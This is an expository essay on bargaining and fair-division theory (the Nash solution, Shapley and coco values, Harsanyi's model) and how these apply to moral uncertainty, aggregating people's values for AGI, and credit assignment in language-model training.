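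Like Harsanyi, Garrabrant imagines someone choosing a policy without knowing which of the affected people she will turn out to be. A utilitarian maximizes expected utility averaged over all the people she might be, so she needs a probability of being each person and a unit for each person's utility. An egalitarian instead maximizes the expected utility of whoever does worst, which requires the same units and a zero point for each person's utility. Garrabrant thinks there is some hope of settling the probabilities and the zero points, but admits he has no idea how to set the units.

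The units of utility matter because the wrong ones let a single person dominate. If Cookie Monster's utility rises by an enormous number with every cookie, a utilitarian would devote everyone else's resources to baking for him. An egalitarian would instead devote everything to cheering up Oscar the Grouch very slightly, because his utility barely rises above zero whatever anyone does, so he is always the worst off.

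Garrabrant shows that once the probabilities and zero points are fixed, some choice of units always makes the utilitarian and the egalitarian recommend the same policy. That policy maximizes the average logarithm of people's expected utilities, or equivalently their weighted product. Changing someone's unit only adds a constant to the average logarithm, so it doesn't affect which policy is chosen. The units can therefore be set so that everyone's expected utility from this policy is 1. By the argument in Nash's proof, no other policy then has an average expected utility above 1, so the utilitarian recommends this one. The egalitarian does too, because any policy that raises someone above 1 must leave someone else below 1 to keep the average from exceeding 1.

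In the example, those units make Q worth (1, 1), and Q then has both the largest total and the largest minimum. Conversely, if a policy gives everyone a utility of 1 and no other policy has a higher average, then no other policy has a higher average logarithm either, because the average of several logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. So any policy that satisfies both camps and gives everyone equal utility must be the Nash solution.

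This result won't persuade a utilitarian who thinks that wellbeing has a real unit. She can grant that some units make the two views agree and still ask why those are the right ones, since Garrabrant derives them from the Nash solution itself. If Cookie Monster really does enjoy cookies that much, she will think he should get more of them. The argument is stronger for someone who doubts that utilities can be compared at all. Garrabrant recommends Nash bargaining as the default in that case, and suggests that even someone who can compare utilities might want it for fairness.

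### Bargaining between moral theories

Because it needs no comparable units, the Nash rule is a natural choice for the parliament of moral theories. In the version that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use, the decision-maker raises each theory's gain to the power of her credence in it before multiplying. With credence *p* in theory A and 1 − *p* in theory B, she maximizes

(*u*ₐ − *d*ₐ)ᵖ × (*u*ᵦ − *d*ᵦ)¹⁻ᵖ.

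If A and B in the running example are moral theories, this rule selects Q whenever her credence in A is between about 17% and 70%. At 90% it selects a lottery with a two-thirds chance of P and a one-third chance of Q, which has a utility of 9 under A and 1.67 under B. A rival approach, which philosophers call "my favourite theory", follows whichever theory has the highest credence. With 51% credence in A it would choose P, even though Q is nearly as good according to A and far better according to B. The Nash rule is much better at finding such compromises.

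The Nash rule also seems to explain why many people who are unsure whether to give to a poverty charity or an animal charity feel drawn to splitting the money. Suppose that under one moral theory only money for the poverty charity has value, under another only money for the animal charity does, and in both cases the value is proportional to the amount. A donor who maximizes a weighted sum of the theories' values gives everything to one charity, unless the two tie. The Nash rule, with the worst result for each theory as the fallback, divides the money in proportion to the donor's credences in the two theories.

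However, the rule ranks splitting the money equally with a lottery that sends the whole sum to one charity, with probabilities equal to her credences, because each theory assigns both options the same expected utility. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as willing to toss a weighted coin. If they are right, the rule recommends splitting for the wrong reason. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that no earlier account of moral uncertainty supports splitting in proportion to credence, and have developed another bargaining approach designed to do so.

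In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that the Nash approach was worse than at least one version of the weighted sum, which weights theories by credence and uses some form of normalization to put them on a common scale. In the published 2024 version, they call it an open question which approach is better. The Nash approach's recommendations also depend heavily on the fallback point that the decision-maker picks for the theories.

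### Deep democracy

The most ambitious proposal would apply the same ideas to everyone at once. John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, addresses people who want the long-term future to go well by their own lights but can't or won't align artificial general intelligence (AGI) to their own values. They may lack the power, think it would be coercive, or fear a destructive race if everyone tried. For them, the next-best option is to align AGI to a process that is "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function".

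The deep democracy John has in mind is the ideal behind bargaining theory and quadratic voting, which lets voters spread a limited budget of votes across issues according to how much they care about each, rather than elections as they exist now. Majority rule can give 51% of voters their way on everything, whereas deep democracy would leave some place in the future even for a person with very unusual values. The proposal also hedges against moral error. If some things turn out to be astronomically more valuable than everything else, a future that includes a little of what each person wants has a good chance of containing some of them.

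Suppose 49% of people want to spread nature to other planets, 1% oppose this because wild animals would suffer there, and 50% don't care. Suppose also that the only question is how much nature to spread, and that each group's utility is proportional to the amount spread or prevented. If we leave out the indifferent half, count the remaining people equally, and take each group's worst result as its fallback, the Nash solution is to spread 98% of the maximum. The minority gets 2% of what it wanted, which matches its share of those who care.

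Now suppose there is a way to spread nature with very little suffering. If the majority thinks this is at least 98% as good as unmodified nature, the Nash rule will select it alone, and the minority could get almost everything it wanted. The best argument for deep democracy is that the two sides of most disagreements don't have exactly opposite preferences, and the rule favors compromises in which one side gives up little and the other gains a lot.

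But the definition describes a goal, and different procedures for reaching it conflict. John treats deep democracy as basically equivalent to enlightened preference utilitarianism, which adds up people's considered preferences and therefore needs comparable units. The Nash rule doesn't need such units and can choose a different outcome. John also wants outcomes to reflect how many people care about something and how much they care. The Nash rule clearly reflects how many people care, but it is less clear whether it reflects how much.

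### How strongly a party cares

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules have the same weakness as normalization, which is that they can treat a mild preference the same as a strong one. Greaves describes someone who is 90% confident that eating meat is permissible and marginally better than abstaining, and 10% confident that it is seriously wrong. Most people would say that she should abstain, since she has little to lose by it, and the weighted sum would probably give the same answer. Under the Nash rule, however, she should eat meat with 90% probability. With only two options, the rule takes into account only which one each theory prefers, so the difference in stakes has no effect.

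The usual defence is that the bargaining problem is too small. Someone with weak views about where to eat can give way on dinner in return for something she cares about more, so a bargain over the whole relationship can be fair even if the choice of restaurant looks one-sided. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example in which this defence works. Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between a utilitarian theory and common-sense morality. The table shows how the two theories value each combination, with the utilitarian theory first.

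| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny bargains over both choices together, with the worst efficient result for each theory as the fallback, the Nash solution is to let two die and reduce extinction risk. This result follows each theory on the issue that matters more under that theory, and it has a value of 9 under both. If she takes the choices one at a time, the solution is to toss a fair coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected value is 0 under both theories.

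So the Nash rule can reflect how much a party cares about one issue compared with others, provided they are all part of the same bargain. This is a good reason to bargain over everything at once, which for deep democracy would mean a single bargain over everything that anyone values. In practice, nobody can describe such a bargain, let alone solve it. Jenny has to divide her life into separate decisions, and her answer depends on how she divides it. Under a weighted sum with fixed weights, the division would not change the answer, as long as both theories treat the two issues as independent.

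Even an all-inclusive bargain doesn't show whether one party cares more than another about everything. In the extreme case, a party doesn't care at all. Greaves points out that the Nash approach becomes nearly useless if someone has any credence in a theory that ranks all outcomes equally. That theory never gains anything over the fallback, so the product is zero for every option. Removing the theory from the bargain fixes this, since it has no preferences to satisfy. But a theory that ranks one outcome very slightly above the others would stay in, with all the influence its credence gives it, and it is strange for so slight a preference to make that much difference.

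Parties with money can show how much they care by paying. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* considers Alice and Bob dividing tokens that matter much more to Bob. Suppose there are 100 tokens, each worth $1 to Alice and $9 to Bob, and that neither gets any without an agreement. Both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rules give them 50 tokens each, worth $50 to Alice and $450 to Bob. If Bob can pay Alice, both rules give him all the tokens, worth $900 to him, and have him pay her $450. The total rises from $500 to $900, although Alice gets the whole increase.

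On this view, the rules were sound and the mistake was to leave payments out of the feasible set. This is convincing for companies and for most people bargaining over modest sums. It doesn't help with moral theories, where no payments can be made. It also unfairly favors the rich when the parties' wealth is very unequal, because a dollar is then a poor measure of how much each party cares.

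## The Shapley value and the coco value

When parties can pay one another, they can adopt the policy with the largest total payoff and then decide how to divide that payoff. Two parties who get nothing without a deal would split the total equally under both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. With three or more parties, a smaller group could often earn part of the total without the others, and it seems fair for the division to reflect that. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the total according to what each party contributes.

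Suppose A owns an oven, and B and C are bakers. None of them can earn anything alone, and B and C can't earn anything together without the oven. A and either baker can earn 60 together. All three can earn 90 together, which is less than twice 60 because the bakers have to share the oven.

If a party's contribution is the amount the total would fall without it, the group can't always pay everyone their full contribution. Here the total is 90, and it falls by 90 if A leaves and by 30 if either baker leaves, so the contributions add up to 150. *The Shapley Value*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the extreme case of a group that earns nothing unless everyone takes part, where each member's contribution is the whole total.

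Shapley's solution is to imagine that the parties join one at a time, and that each gets whatever it adds to the total on joining. This depends on the order, so he averages over every possible order. Three parties can join in six orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 30 | 0 |
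| C, B, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 20 | 20 |

In general, write *v*(*S*) for what a coalition *S* can earn, and *n* for the number of parties. The Shapley value of party *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition *S* that doesn't include *i*, the empty one among them, and |*S*| is the number of parties in *S*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before *i*. For A, it is 1/3 for joining first, 1/6 for joining after B alone, 1/6 for joining after C alone and 1/3 for joining last. So A gets 0/3 + 60/6 + 60/6 + 90/3 = 50.

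### Shapley's axioms

Nobody actually arrives in a random order, so the averaging needs a better justification than the story. Like Nash, Shapley started from conditions that any reasonable rule should satisfy:

- Efficiency. The payments add up to everything the parties can earn together.
- Symmetry. Two parties that add the same amount to every coalition get the same payment.
- Null player. A party that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing. This suits business partners better than it suits people who are unable to contribute.
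- Additivity. If the same parties have two separate ventures, each party's payment for both together is the sum of its payments for each.

Shapley's own list had only three axioms because one of them covered both efficiency and the null player (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Shapley value*). The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all the axioms.

The bakery shows why, because we can split it into three ventures: one that earns 60 whenever A and B both take part, one that earns 60 whenever A and C both take part, and one that loses 30 whenever all three take part. For every coalition, the ventures' earnings add up to the bakery's. In each venture, the parties it requires are interchangeable and anyone else is a null player, so the first three axioms determine the payments. By additivity, each party's payment in the bakery is the sum of its payments in the three ventures.

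| Venture | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 60 with A and B | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Earns 60 with A and C | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Loses 30 with all three | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Total | 50 | 20 | 20 |

Every game of this kind splits into such ventures in exactly one way, so the same argument works for any number of parties. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that it is enough to accept the axioms for the game at hand, its subgames, and the games that result from adding and subtracting these, rather than for all games, many of which nobody will ever play.

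### What dropping additivity allows

Among business partners, the first three axioms are hard to dispute. Additivity is easier to doubt, and many other rules satisfy the first three without it. One splits the total equally among all parties except null players, which would give A, B and C 30 each. Another, the nucleolus, defines a coalition's complaint as what it could earn alone minus what its members receive, and makes the largest complaint as small as possible. It gives A 60 and each baker 15. So without additivity, A's payment could reasonably be anything from 30 to 60, and perhaps more.

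The case for additivity is that parties shouldn't gain or lose from the way someone bundles their ventures. If A also earns 30 by renting out a garage, which has nothing to do with the bakers, equal division of the new total of 120 would give each baker 10 of the rent. Under the Shapley value, A keeps all of it. The Nash rule is not additive, which is why Jenny's answer to her two moral choices depended on whether she bargained over them together.

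Additivity also means that it makes no difference whether the parties agree on payments before or after a coin toss decides which of two ventures they will carry out. A party whose utility is linear in money, as transferable utility requires, has no reason to accept less from one venture in return for insurance against doing badly in the other. A party that wants such insurance is therefore objecting to the assumption of linear utility. The Shapley value can also be derived without additivity, from efficiency, symmetry and the requirement that a party's payment depend only on its own marginal contributions.

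A better reason to consider other rules is that some members may be able to earn more by leaving the group than by accepting the Shapley value. *Multi-Attribute Coalitional Games* (Ieong and Shoham, 2006) distinguishes the Shapley value from the core, the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on by leaving. Suppose the oven is so small that the second baker adds nothing, and all three parties together earn only 60. The Shapley value gives A 40 and each baker 10. A and B then receive 50 between them but could earn 60 by dropping C. The only division in the core gives A everything, because the bakers can always undercut each other. That division may be unfair, but firms that are free to leave might not accept any other.

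### What the rule needs to know

The Shapley value requires a number for what each coalition could achieve. It also requires transferable utility, since otherwise there is no single total to divide. Companies may roughly satisfy both requirements, but moral theories satisfy neither. Later rules are meant to work without transferable utility.

The Shapley value also doesn't choose an action. If the parties choosing between policies P, Q and R could pay each other, it would split Q's total equally between them, but it wouldn't help them choose Q. A developer deciding how a chatbot should answer a divisive question has to choose a policy, and the Shapley value has nothing to divide unless someone will compensate the users who dislike that policy.

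Describing each coalition by a single number can also leave out information that matters. *Bargaining with transfers* (Curello and Jindani, 2025) describes two towns that might build a park together at a cost of 10. Location A is worth 10 to the first town and 5 to the second, and location B is worth 5 to the first and 8 to the second. Location A is better overall and leaves a surplus of 5 after the cost. Neither town would gain anything by paying for a park alone, so the Shapley value gives each town 2.5.

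Curello and Jindani instead let each town make a claim based on its favourite location. In the simplest version, the claims are 10 and 8. Each town gets half of the total benefit of 15, plus or minus the difference between its claim and the average claim. After the towns split the cost, the first gains 3.5 and the second gains 1.5. Without location B, the gains would be 5 and 0, so the second town benefits from having B as an alternative even though nobody builds there. Their rule satisfies additivity and needs no information about coalitions, but it does need the list of options, so it carries the same risk that a party will add extreme demands to the list.

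### The cost of computing it

The number of coalitions roughly doubles with each additional party. Thirty parties can form more than a billion, so listing what each coalition could earn soon becomes impossible. Even when a game has a shorter description, the Shapley value can be hard to compute. Ieong and Shoham note that computing it is #P-hard for weighted voting, where a coalition wins if its members hold enough votes. That makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions to problems for which even finding one may be difficult, and nobody knows an efficient method.

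The Shapley value is much easier to compute in some games. If a coalition's worth is the market value of the gold and copper its members own, each party's Shapley value is the market value of its own metal. More generally, if the total is a sum of parts and each part involves only a few parties, additivity lets you solve the parts separately, as with the bakery. When no shortcut exists, you can average each party's contributions over a random sample of orders. This usually gives a good enough estimate, but someone still has to find out what each sampled coalition could achieve, which may take the most work.

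### The coco value

The coco value fills some of these gaps for two parties. It starts from the actions available to each party, so it selects actions as well as payments and doesn't need a separately supplied fallback point. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) introduced the name, short for "cooperative-competitive", for an older solution. Kalai and Kalai found that when two parties can make payments and have all the relevant information, the major earlier proposals by Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten all lead to this solution.

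Suppose the parties' payoffs from some combination of actions are *a* and *b*, in money. We can write them as

(*a*, *b*) = ((*a* + *b*)/2, (*a* + *b*)/2) + ((*a* − *b*)/2, (*b* − *a*)/2).

In the first part, both parties receive the same amount, while the second is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one gains the other loses. The right approach to each part alone is fairly clear. In the first, the parties should choose whatever is best for both. In the second, each should maximize the payoff it can guarantee itself. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that these two guaranteed payoffs sum to zero, provided the parties may randomize. The coco value is the sum of the results of the two parts.

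*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) uses the example of two hot-dog sellers, here called Alice and Bob and given simpler numbers. There are 100 customers at the beach and 50 at the airport. Alice makes $2 per customer and Bob makes $1. If they go to the same place, they share the customers equally.

| Alice goes to | Bob goes to | Alice earns | Bob earns | Average | Half of Alice's lead |
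|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | Airport | 200 | 50 | 125 | 75 |
| Beach | Beach | 100 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Airport | Beach | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Airport | Airport | 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 12.5 |

In the shared-interest part, both sellers receive the average of their profits. That average is highest, at 125, when Alice takes the beach and Bob takes the airport. In the zero-sum part, Alice tries to maximize her lead over Bob, and Bob tries to minimize it. Alice does better at the beach wherever Bob goes, and Bob's best response is to go there too, which gives Alice 25 and Bob −25. So the coco value is 125 + 25 = 150 for Alice and 125 − 25 = 100 for Bob.

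Alice goes to the beach alone and earns 200, Bob earns 50 at the airport, and Alice pays him 50. Both are 50 better off than if they had both gone to the beach. Bob's payment depends on his ability to compete with Alice at the beach, and people disagree about whether a rule should reward a party for that kind of power.

If the sellers can't pay each other and the fallback is both selling at the beach, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for who gets the beach alone. This is worth 150 to Alice and 75 to Bob, so the ability to pay helps Bob and doesn't hurt Alice. In Kalai and Kalai's original version, which has larger profits, payments help both sellers, raising the first seller's result from 420 to 440 and the second's from 140 to 240.

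Payments can also make it worthwhile for one party to help the other at its own expense. In another of Kalai and Kalai's examples, only one party has a choice. It can do nothing, or it can lose $1 to give the other party $3. Under the coco value, it gives up the $1 and receives $2 in return, which leaves each party with $1.

Kalai and Kalai show that the coco value is the only solution for two parties that satisfies five axioms:

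- Pareto optimality. The parties obtain the largest possible total.
- Payoff dominance. If one party earns more than the other whatever they both do, it also ends up with more.
- Shift invariance. If a party receives a fixed bonus whatever anyone does, its value rises by exactly that bonus.
- Redundant strategies. A new action that is equivalent to choosing at random among existing ones changes nothing.
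- Monotonicity in strategies. Gaining an additional action never lowers a party's value.

Monotonicity in strategies is the most attractive of these. When parties act independently, having an extra option can hurt you, because others will respond to the chance that you'll use it. Under the coco value, no party has reason to hide what it can do. Payoff dominance is more questionable as a fairness principle, since it rules out any scheme that compensates the weaker party enough to make the two equal.

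The coco value is also easy to compute from the table of payoffs, although the table can be enormous. But the parties must be able to make binding agreements and payments, and they must care only about the average amount of money they receive. Kalai and Kalai extend the value to parties with private information if everyone can check the relevant facts afterwards. People can check a weather forecast this way, but not how much someone enjoys owning a painting. An AI system that serves several people will often rely on information that can't be checked, since much of what it needs to know is how strongly they feel about things.

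### Many parties

The minimax theorem covers only two sides, so the coco value doesn't immediately extend to larger groups. Diffractor, the LessWrong writer who objected to Nash's independence axiom, extends it by considering every way of dividing the parties into two camps. A game with three parties splits into four games. In one, all three share the same interests. In each of the others, one party competes against the other two, who act as a team. Each party's payoffs in the four games add up to its payoff in the original. Solving the games separately and adding the results gives a kind of Shapley value.

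We can see the connection by calculating the bakery's Shapley values in another way. For each coalition, we take what it can earn and subtract what everyone outside it can earn. For each party, we then average these differences over its coalitions of each size, and average the results over the sizes. For example, B alone earns nothing while A and C can earn 60, so B's average for size one is −60. B's coalitions of size two are with A, which gives 60 − 0, and with C, which gives 0 − 0, so the average is 30.

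| Size of coalition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | −60 | −60 |
| Two | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Three | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Average | 50 | 20 | 20 |

This gives the same result as before because it only regroups the terms of the Shapley formula. It makes sense to calculate a coalition's earnings in the bakery without considering what the others are doing, but not in most strategic situations, where each side's actions affect the other. Diffractor therefore replaces the simple difference with the result of a contest. The coalition chooses its actions to maximize its own total minus everyone else's, while everyone else acts together to minimize that difference. For Alice and Bob, the contest takes place at the beach and gives Alice a lead of 50. Averaging this with their joint total of 250 gives Alice's coco value, 150.

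Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, derive the same formula from axioms. They trace the idea to Harsanyi, who proposed it in 1963 as an improvement on how Shapley had measured a coalition's worth. Shapley, following von Neumann and Morgenstern, had used the maximin payoff, the most a coalition can guarantee itself whatever the others do. A problem with this measure is that a coalition may need one action to protect its own payoff and a different one to limit the others' payoffs.

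Kohlberg and Neyman give an example in which one party can cooperate, guaranteeing itself 1, or shut everything down, leaving both parties with 0. The other party can guarantee itself nothing, and together they can earn 6. The Shapley value based on these guarantees gives the first party 3.5 and the second 2.5. But the first party can't earn 1 while holding the other to 0. The best it can do in a contest is tie, so the division based on the contest gives each party 3. If shutting down also reduced the first party's payoff by 1, the guarantees would stay the same, but the division based on the contest would change to 2.5 and 3.5. The contest is the better measure here because it accounts for how much a threat would hurt the party making it.

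Kohlberg and Neyman use versions of Shapley's four axioms and add one about threats. Under this axiom, each party gets zero if every contest between a coalition and the remaining parties is a tie and the most that all the parties can earn together is zero. Kohlberg and Neyman don't use Kalai and Kalai's payoff dominance axiom, which they consider unreasonable for more than two parties.

The extension requires a lot of computation. Ten parties can divide into two camps in 511 ways, and working out each contest means considering every combination of actions that the members of each camp could take. The extension also assumes that when a coalition breaks away, everyone else unites to minimize its lead. That is plausible for rival alliances, but it seems a strange way to measure the position of a small group that the others would ignore.

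### Credit assignment in machine learning

Machine learning researchers mostly use the Shapley value to work out how much each input contributed to a result they already know how to score, not to resolve conflicts. Two recent applications to language models could easily be mistaken for ways of combining people's preferences.

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, treat sources of human or AI preference data as the players. A coalition's worth is the score of a model trained on its data, so calculating the Shapley values directly for nine sources would take 511 training runs. They reduce this to nine by training one model on each source and measuring how the training changes the log-probabilities of different responses. If each model learned its data perfectly, these changes would add up across sources,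 so the nine models would be enough to estimate how a model trained on any combination of sources would rank a fixed set of responses.

Real training is imperfect, so they checked the estimates against models trained on three, six or nine sources in sequence. Across four base models, the error was at most twice the variation from repeating the same training with different random seeds. This is good evidence that the shortcut works at the scale they tested, though it can only score existing responses, not generate new ones.

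Tamine and colleagues stress that a data source's value depends on the chosen measure. They used three reward models as judges and found broadly similar results, but two of the sources, ShareGPT and UltraChat, stood apart from the rest under one judge in particular. Suppose one group of annotators prefers blunt answers and another prefers gentle ones. If the judge scores gentle answers higher, the second group's data will get a high Shapley value and the first group's a low or negative one. Because the calculation assumes the judge's preference, it could help a developer decide how to share revenue among data suppliers, but not which kind of answer the chatbot should give.

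In the other application, the players are candidate answers. A user who asks for three travel suggestions will probably follow only the best one, so the natural reward for the whole set is the rating of its best member. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, would give all three suggestions that same reward, and the model would learn to produce weak suggestions along with good ones. *ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the reward among the suggestions by Shapley value.

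Suppose the three suggestions have ratings of 5, 4 and 3. All three can supply a rating of at least 3, so they share those 3 points equally. Only the top two can supply the fourth point, so they get half each, and only the best can supply the fifth. The shares are 2.5, 1.5 and 1, which add up to 5. For training, Ai and colleagues multiply each share by three to keep the average reward at 5. Because a coalition's value is its best rating, the shares can be calculated without going through every coalition, and the number of steps grows at most with the square of the number of suggestions.

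They tested it by training the language model Qwen3-8B on several tasks, and compared it with GRPO and with a method that rewards only the best candidate:

| Task and measure | GRPO | Best candidate only | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing papers (score out of 1) | 0.658 | 0.642 | 0.672 |
| Writing code (share of problems solved) | 0.465 | 0.418 | 0.510 |
| Recommending films, with viewing history (rating out of 5) | 3.710 | 3.550 | 4.141 |
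| Recommending films, without history (rating out of 5) | 3.627 | 2.497 | 3.821 |

The Shapley version did best every time, although the improvement in summarizing was small. Rewarding only the best candidate did worst, which suggests that partial credit for good runners-up helps training. But the candidates, such as travel suggestions, have no preferences, and all the ratings come from one user or one judge, so the method has no conflict between utility functions to resolve.

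## Shapley shares without a common currency

The Shapley value and the coco value both require transferable utility, which is rare in alignment. Sub-agents, like moral theories, have no currency to transfer between them, and a dollar is worth more to some of a chatbot's users than to others. Two AIs that might merge could trade raw materials, but each extra tonne might be worth less to an AI than the last. Economists call utility non-transferable in such cases.

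Diffractor argued on LessWrong in 2022 that you can still calculate Shapley shares without a common currency if you invent one. On this view, the Nash bargaining solution, the Shapley value and the coco value are one solution applied to different situations. Harsanyi had already derived the same solution in a different way in 1963.

### Exchange rates from the slope of the frontier

The method tests one point at a time:

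1. Pick a point on the Pareto frontier.
2. Use the slope of the frontier there to find how much utility one party loses when another gains a little. This gives an exchange rate between each party's utility and an imaginary currency.
3. Convert everyone's utilities into the currency, pretend the parties can pay each other in it, and calculate their Shapley or coco shares.
4. Convert the shares back into utilities. If they match the point you started from, accept it.

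At an accepted point, the calculation calls for no payments, so it doesn't matter that the currency doesn't exist.

Suppose A and B can reach any pair of non-negative utilities whose squares add up to at most 1, and the fallback is (0, 0). The frontier is a quarter circle. At (0.8, 0.6), a small gain for A lowers B's utility by four thirds as much, so we can weight A's utility by 0.8 and B's by 0.6. The weighted total there is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1. Neither party can get anything alone, so each receives half of this total. Converted back to their own utilities, that is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, for A and 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, for B.

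| Point tested | Price of A's utility | Price of B's utility | Shares converted back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 | (0.63, 0.83) | Infeasible |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.71 | (0.71, 0.71) | Accepted |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | (0.83, 0.63) | Infeasible |

At (0.8, 0.6), a unit of B's utility is worth less in the common currency than a unit of A's, so an equal share of the currency would give B more utility than the feasible set allows. Only the point where both get about 0.71 passes the test, and it is also the Nash solution.

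The two methods always agree when two parties bargain from a fixed fallback. An accepted point gives both parties equal gains in the currency, so the prices must be inversely proportional to their gains in utility, and these are the Nash solution's weights. In the running example, where policy Q is worth (7, 5), the prices are 1/7 and 1/5. Each party's share is 1, which converts back to 7 and 5. Multiplying all of A's utilities by 10 divides A's price by 10 and doesn't change the chosen policy. Because Q is a corner of the frontier, it also maximizes total value at other prices. Prices of 1 and 1 would give each party 6, which is infeasible, but a corner is accepted if at least one set of prices at which it maximizes total value gives shares that convert back to it.

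The method also works when nobody has specified a fallback. Alice and Bob, the hot-dog sellers, earn $200 and $50 if Alice has the beach to herself, and $100 each if Bob has it to himself. If they can't pay each other, the frontier is the straight line between these outcomes, along which Bob gains $1 for every $2 Alice loses. A dollar is therefore worth 1 unit of currency for Alice and 2 for Bob, and the largest total is 300 units. In the contest that sets the coco shares, both go to the beach, where Alice earns $100 and Bob earns $50. That is 100 units each, so neither has a lead and they split the 300 equally. Alice gets $150 and Bob gets $75.

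A coin toss for the beach gives them exactly that, as it did under the Nash rule, but the fallback we previously had to assume now comes from the contest.

*A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) connects the two rules in another way. It splits bargaining solutions into parts, much as Kalai and Kalai split games into a shared-interest part and a competitive part, and bases an axiom on the split. The Nash solution is the only rule that satisfies this axiom and is independent of the units of utility. This characterization doesn't assume Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives, so it is useful to anyone who distrusts that axiom.

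### Harsanyi's model

Harsanyi (1963), in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game*, started from the Nash solution and let the parties choose their own fallback. With two parties, each decides what it will do if talks fail, knowing that the Nash solution will determine the agreement based on those choices. Each party benefits from choosing an action that would hurt the other more than itself, when their losses are compared at the exchange rate between their utilities in the eventual agreement.

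With more parties, every coalition bargains over its own gains. Harsanyi supposed that each coalition pays its members a dividend, and that a party collects dividends from every coalition it belongs to. Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, gives a precise version. If coalition *S* were on its own, party *i* would get the utility *xᵢ*(*S*), where

*λᵢ* × *xᵢ*(*S*) = Σ *ξ*(*T*).

Here *λᵢ* is the weight on *i*'s utility, *ξ*(*T*) is the dividend that coalition *T* gives each of its members, and the sum runs over every coalition within *S* that includes *i*. Dividends are measured in weighted utility, are equal for all members of a coalition, and can be negative. They must use up everything the coalition can achieve. The outcome for the whole group must have the largest total weighted utility of any feasible outcome, using the same weights.

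The bakery from the previous section is a simple case, because the parties can pay each other in money and all the prices are 1. The dividends are then the payments each party received from the three ventures.

Hart also describes a shortcut that avoids calculating dividends. Each coalition is assigned a number, called its potential, and each party receives the amount by which the potential would fall without it. Requiring these payments to add up to what the coalition can earn determines all the potentials, starting with the smallest coalitions. In the bakery, the potential is 0 for each party alone and for the two bakers together, 30 for A with either baker, and 50 for all three. A therefore gets 50 − 0 = 50 and each baker gets 50 − 30 = 20, which are their Shapley values. Without payments, the same method works once you fix the prices, but you then have to check that they fit the frontier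 at the resulting point.

An equivalent definition requires the outcome to be both egalitarian and utilitarian under the same weighting of the players' utilities. This resembles Garrabrant's argument for the Nash solution, except that the egalitarian condition also depends on what smaller coalitions could achieve.

### The equivalence theorem

Diffractor reached Harsanyi's solution from the coco value, by asking which points on the frontier would survive if the currency test applied to every coalition. The resulting definition shares most of its conditions with the 1963 model as Diffractor restates it. In both, the whole group reaches the frontier, one set of prices applies to every coalition, and each coalition acts to maximize its lead over everyone else in an imagined contest. But Diffractor requires a coalition to divide its payoff into Shapley shares based on the contests, while Harsanyi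 requires members to gain equally, in the currency, over a fallback calculated from what they would get in smaller coalitions.

Diffractor proves that these two ways of dividing the payoff are the same. The proof starts by writing a party's payoff as the sum of its dividends. Members of a coalition get equal dividends, so each dividend equals the average over the coalition's members. After this substitution, each smaller coalition's total appears many times, with plus and minus signs. The terms that remain after cancellation are the Shapley formula. A similar calculation derives equal gains from Shapley shares.

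If the parties can pay each other, the prices are the same everywhere on the frontier, so no search is necessary and the solution is the coco value or its extension to many parties. If nothing happens without everyone's consent, the smaller coalitions get only the fallback, and the solution is Nash's. Most designers would treat a set of moral theories this way, because the theories can't form separate alliances. In that case, the unified solution only adds another argument for the Nash rule. It adds more when the parties are companies, states or AI systems that could make a deal without the others. Even then, Diffractor thought it would be a terrible idea to adopt the solution automatically, because the imagined contests reward threats.

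### Whether a solution exists

Harsanyi proved that his model has a solution under three assumptions. Utilities must be bounded, so that no party can gain or lose without limit. The feasible set must have as many dimensions as there are parties, which rules out two parties with identical preferences. The frontier must be smooth, so that each point on it has only one set of relative weights on the parties' utilities.

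Real problems often violate these assumptions. Two users of a chatbot may well have identical preferences, and any choice among a short list of policies produces corners like Q. Harsanyi noted that you can treat a frontier with corners as the limit of smoother and smoother ones. Diffractor expected a similar argument to work for feasible sets with too few dimensions, but didn't prove it. Unlimited side payments violate the first assumption, but the coco value still gives a solution in that case.

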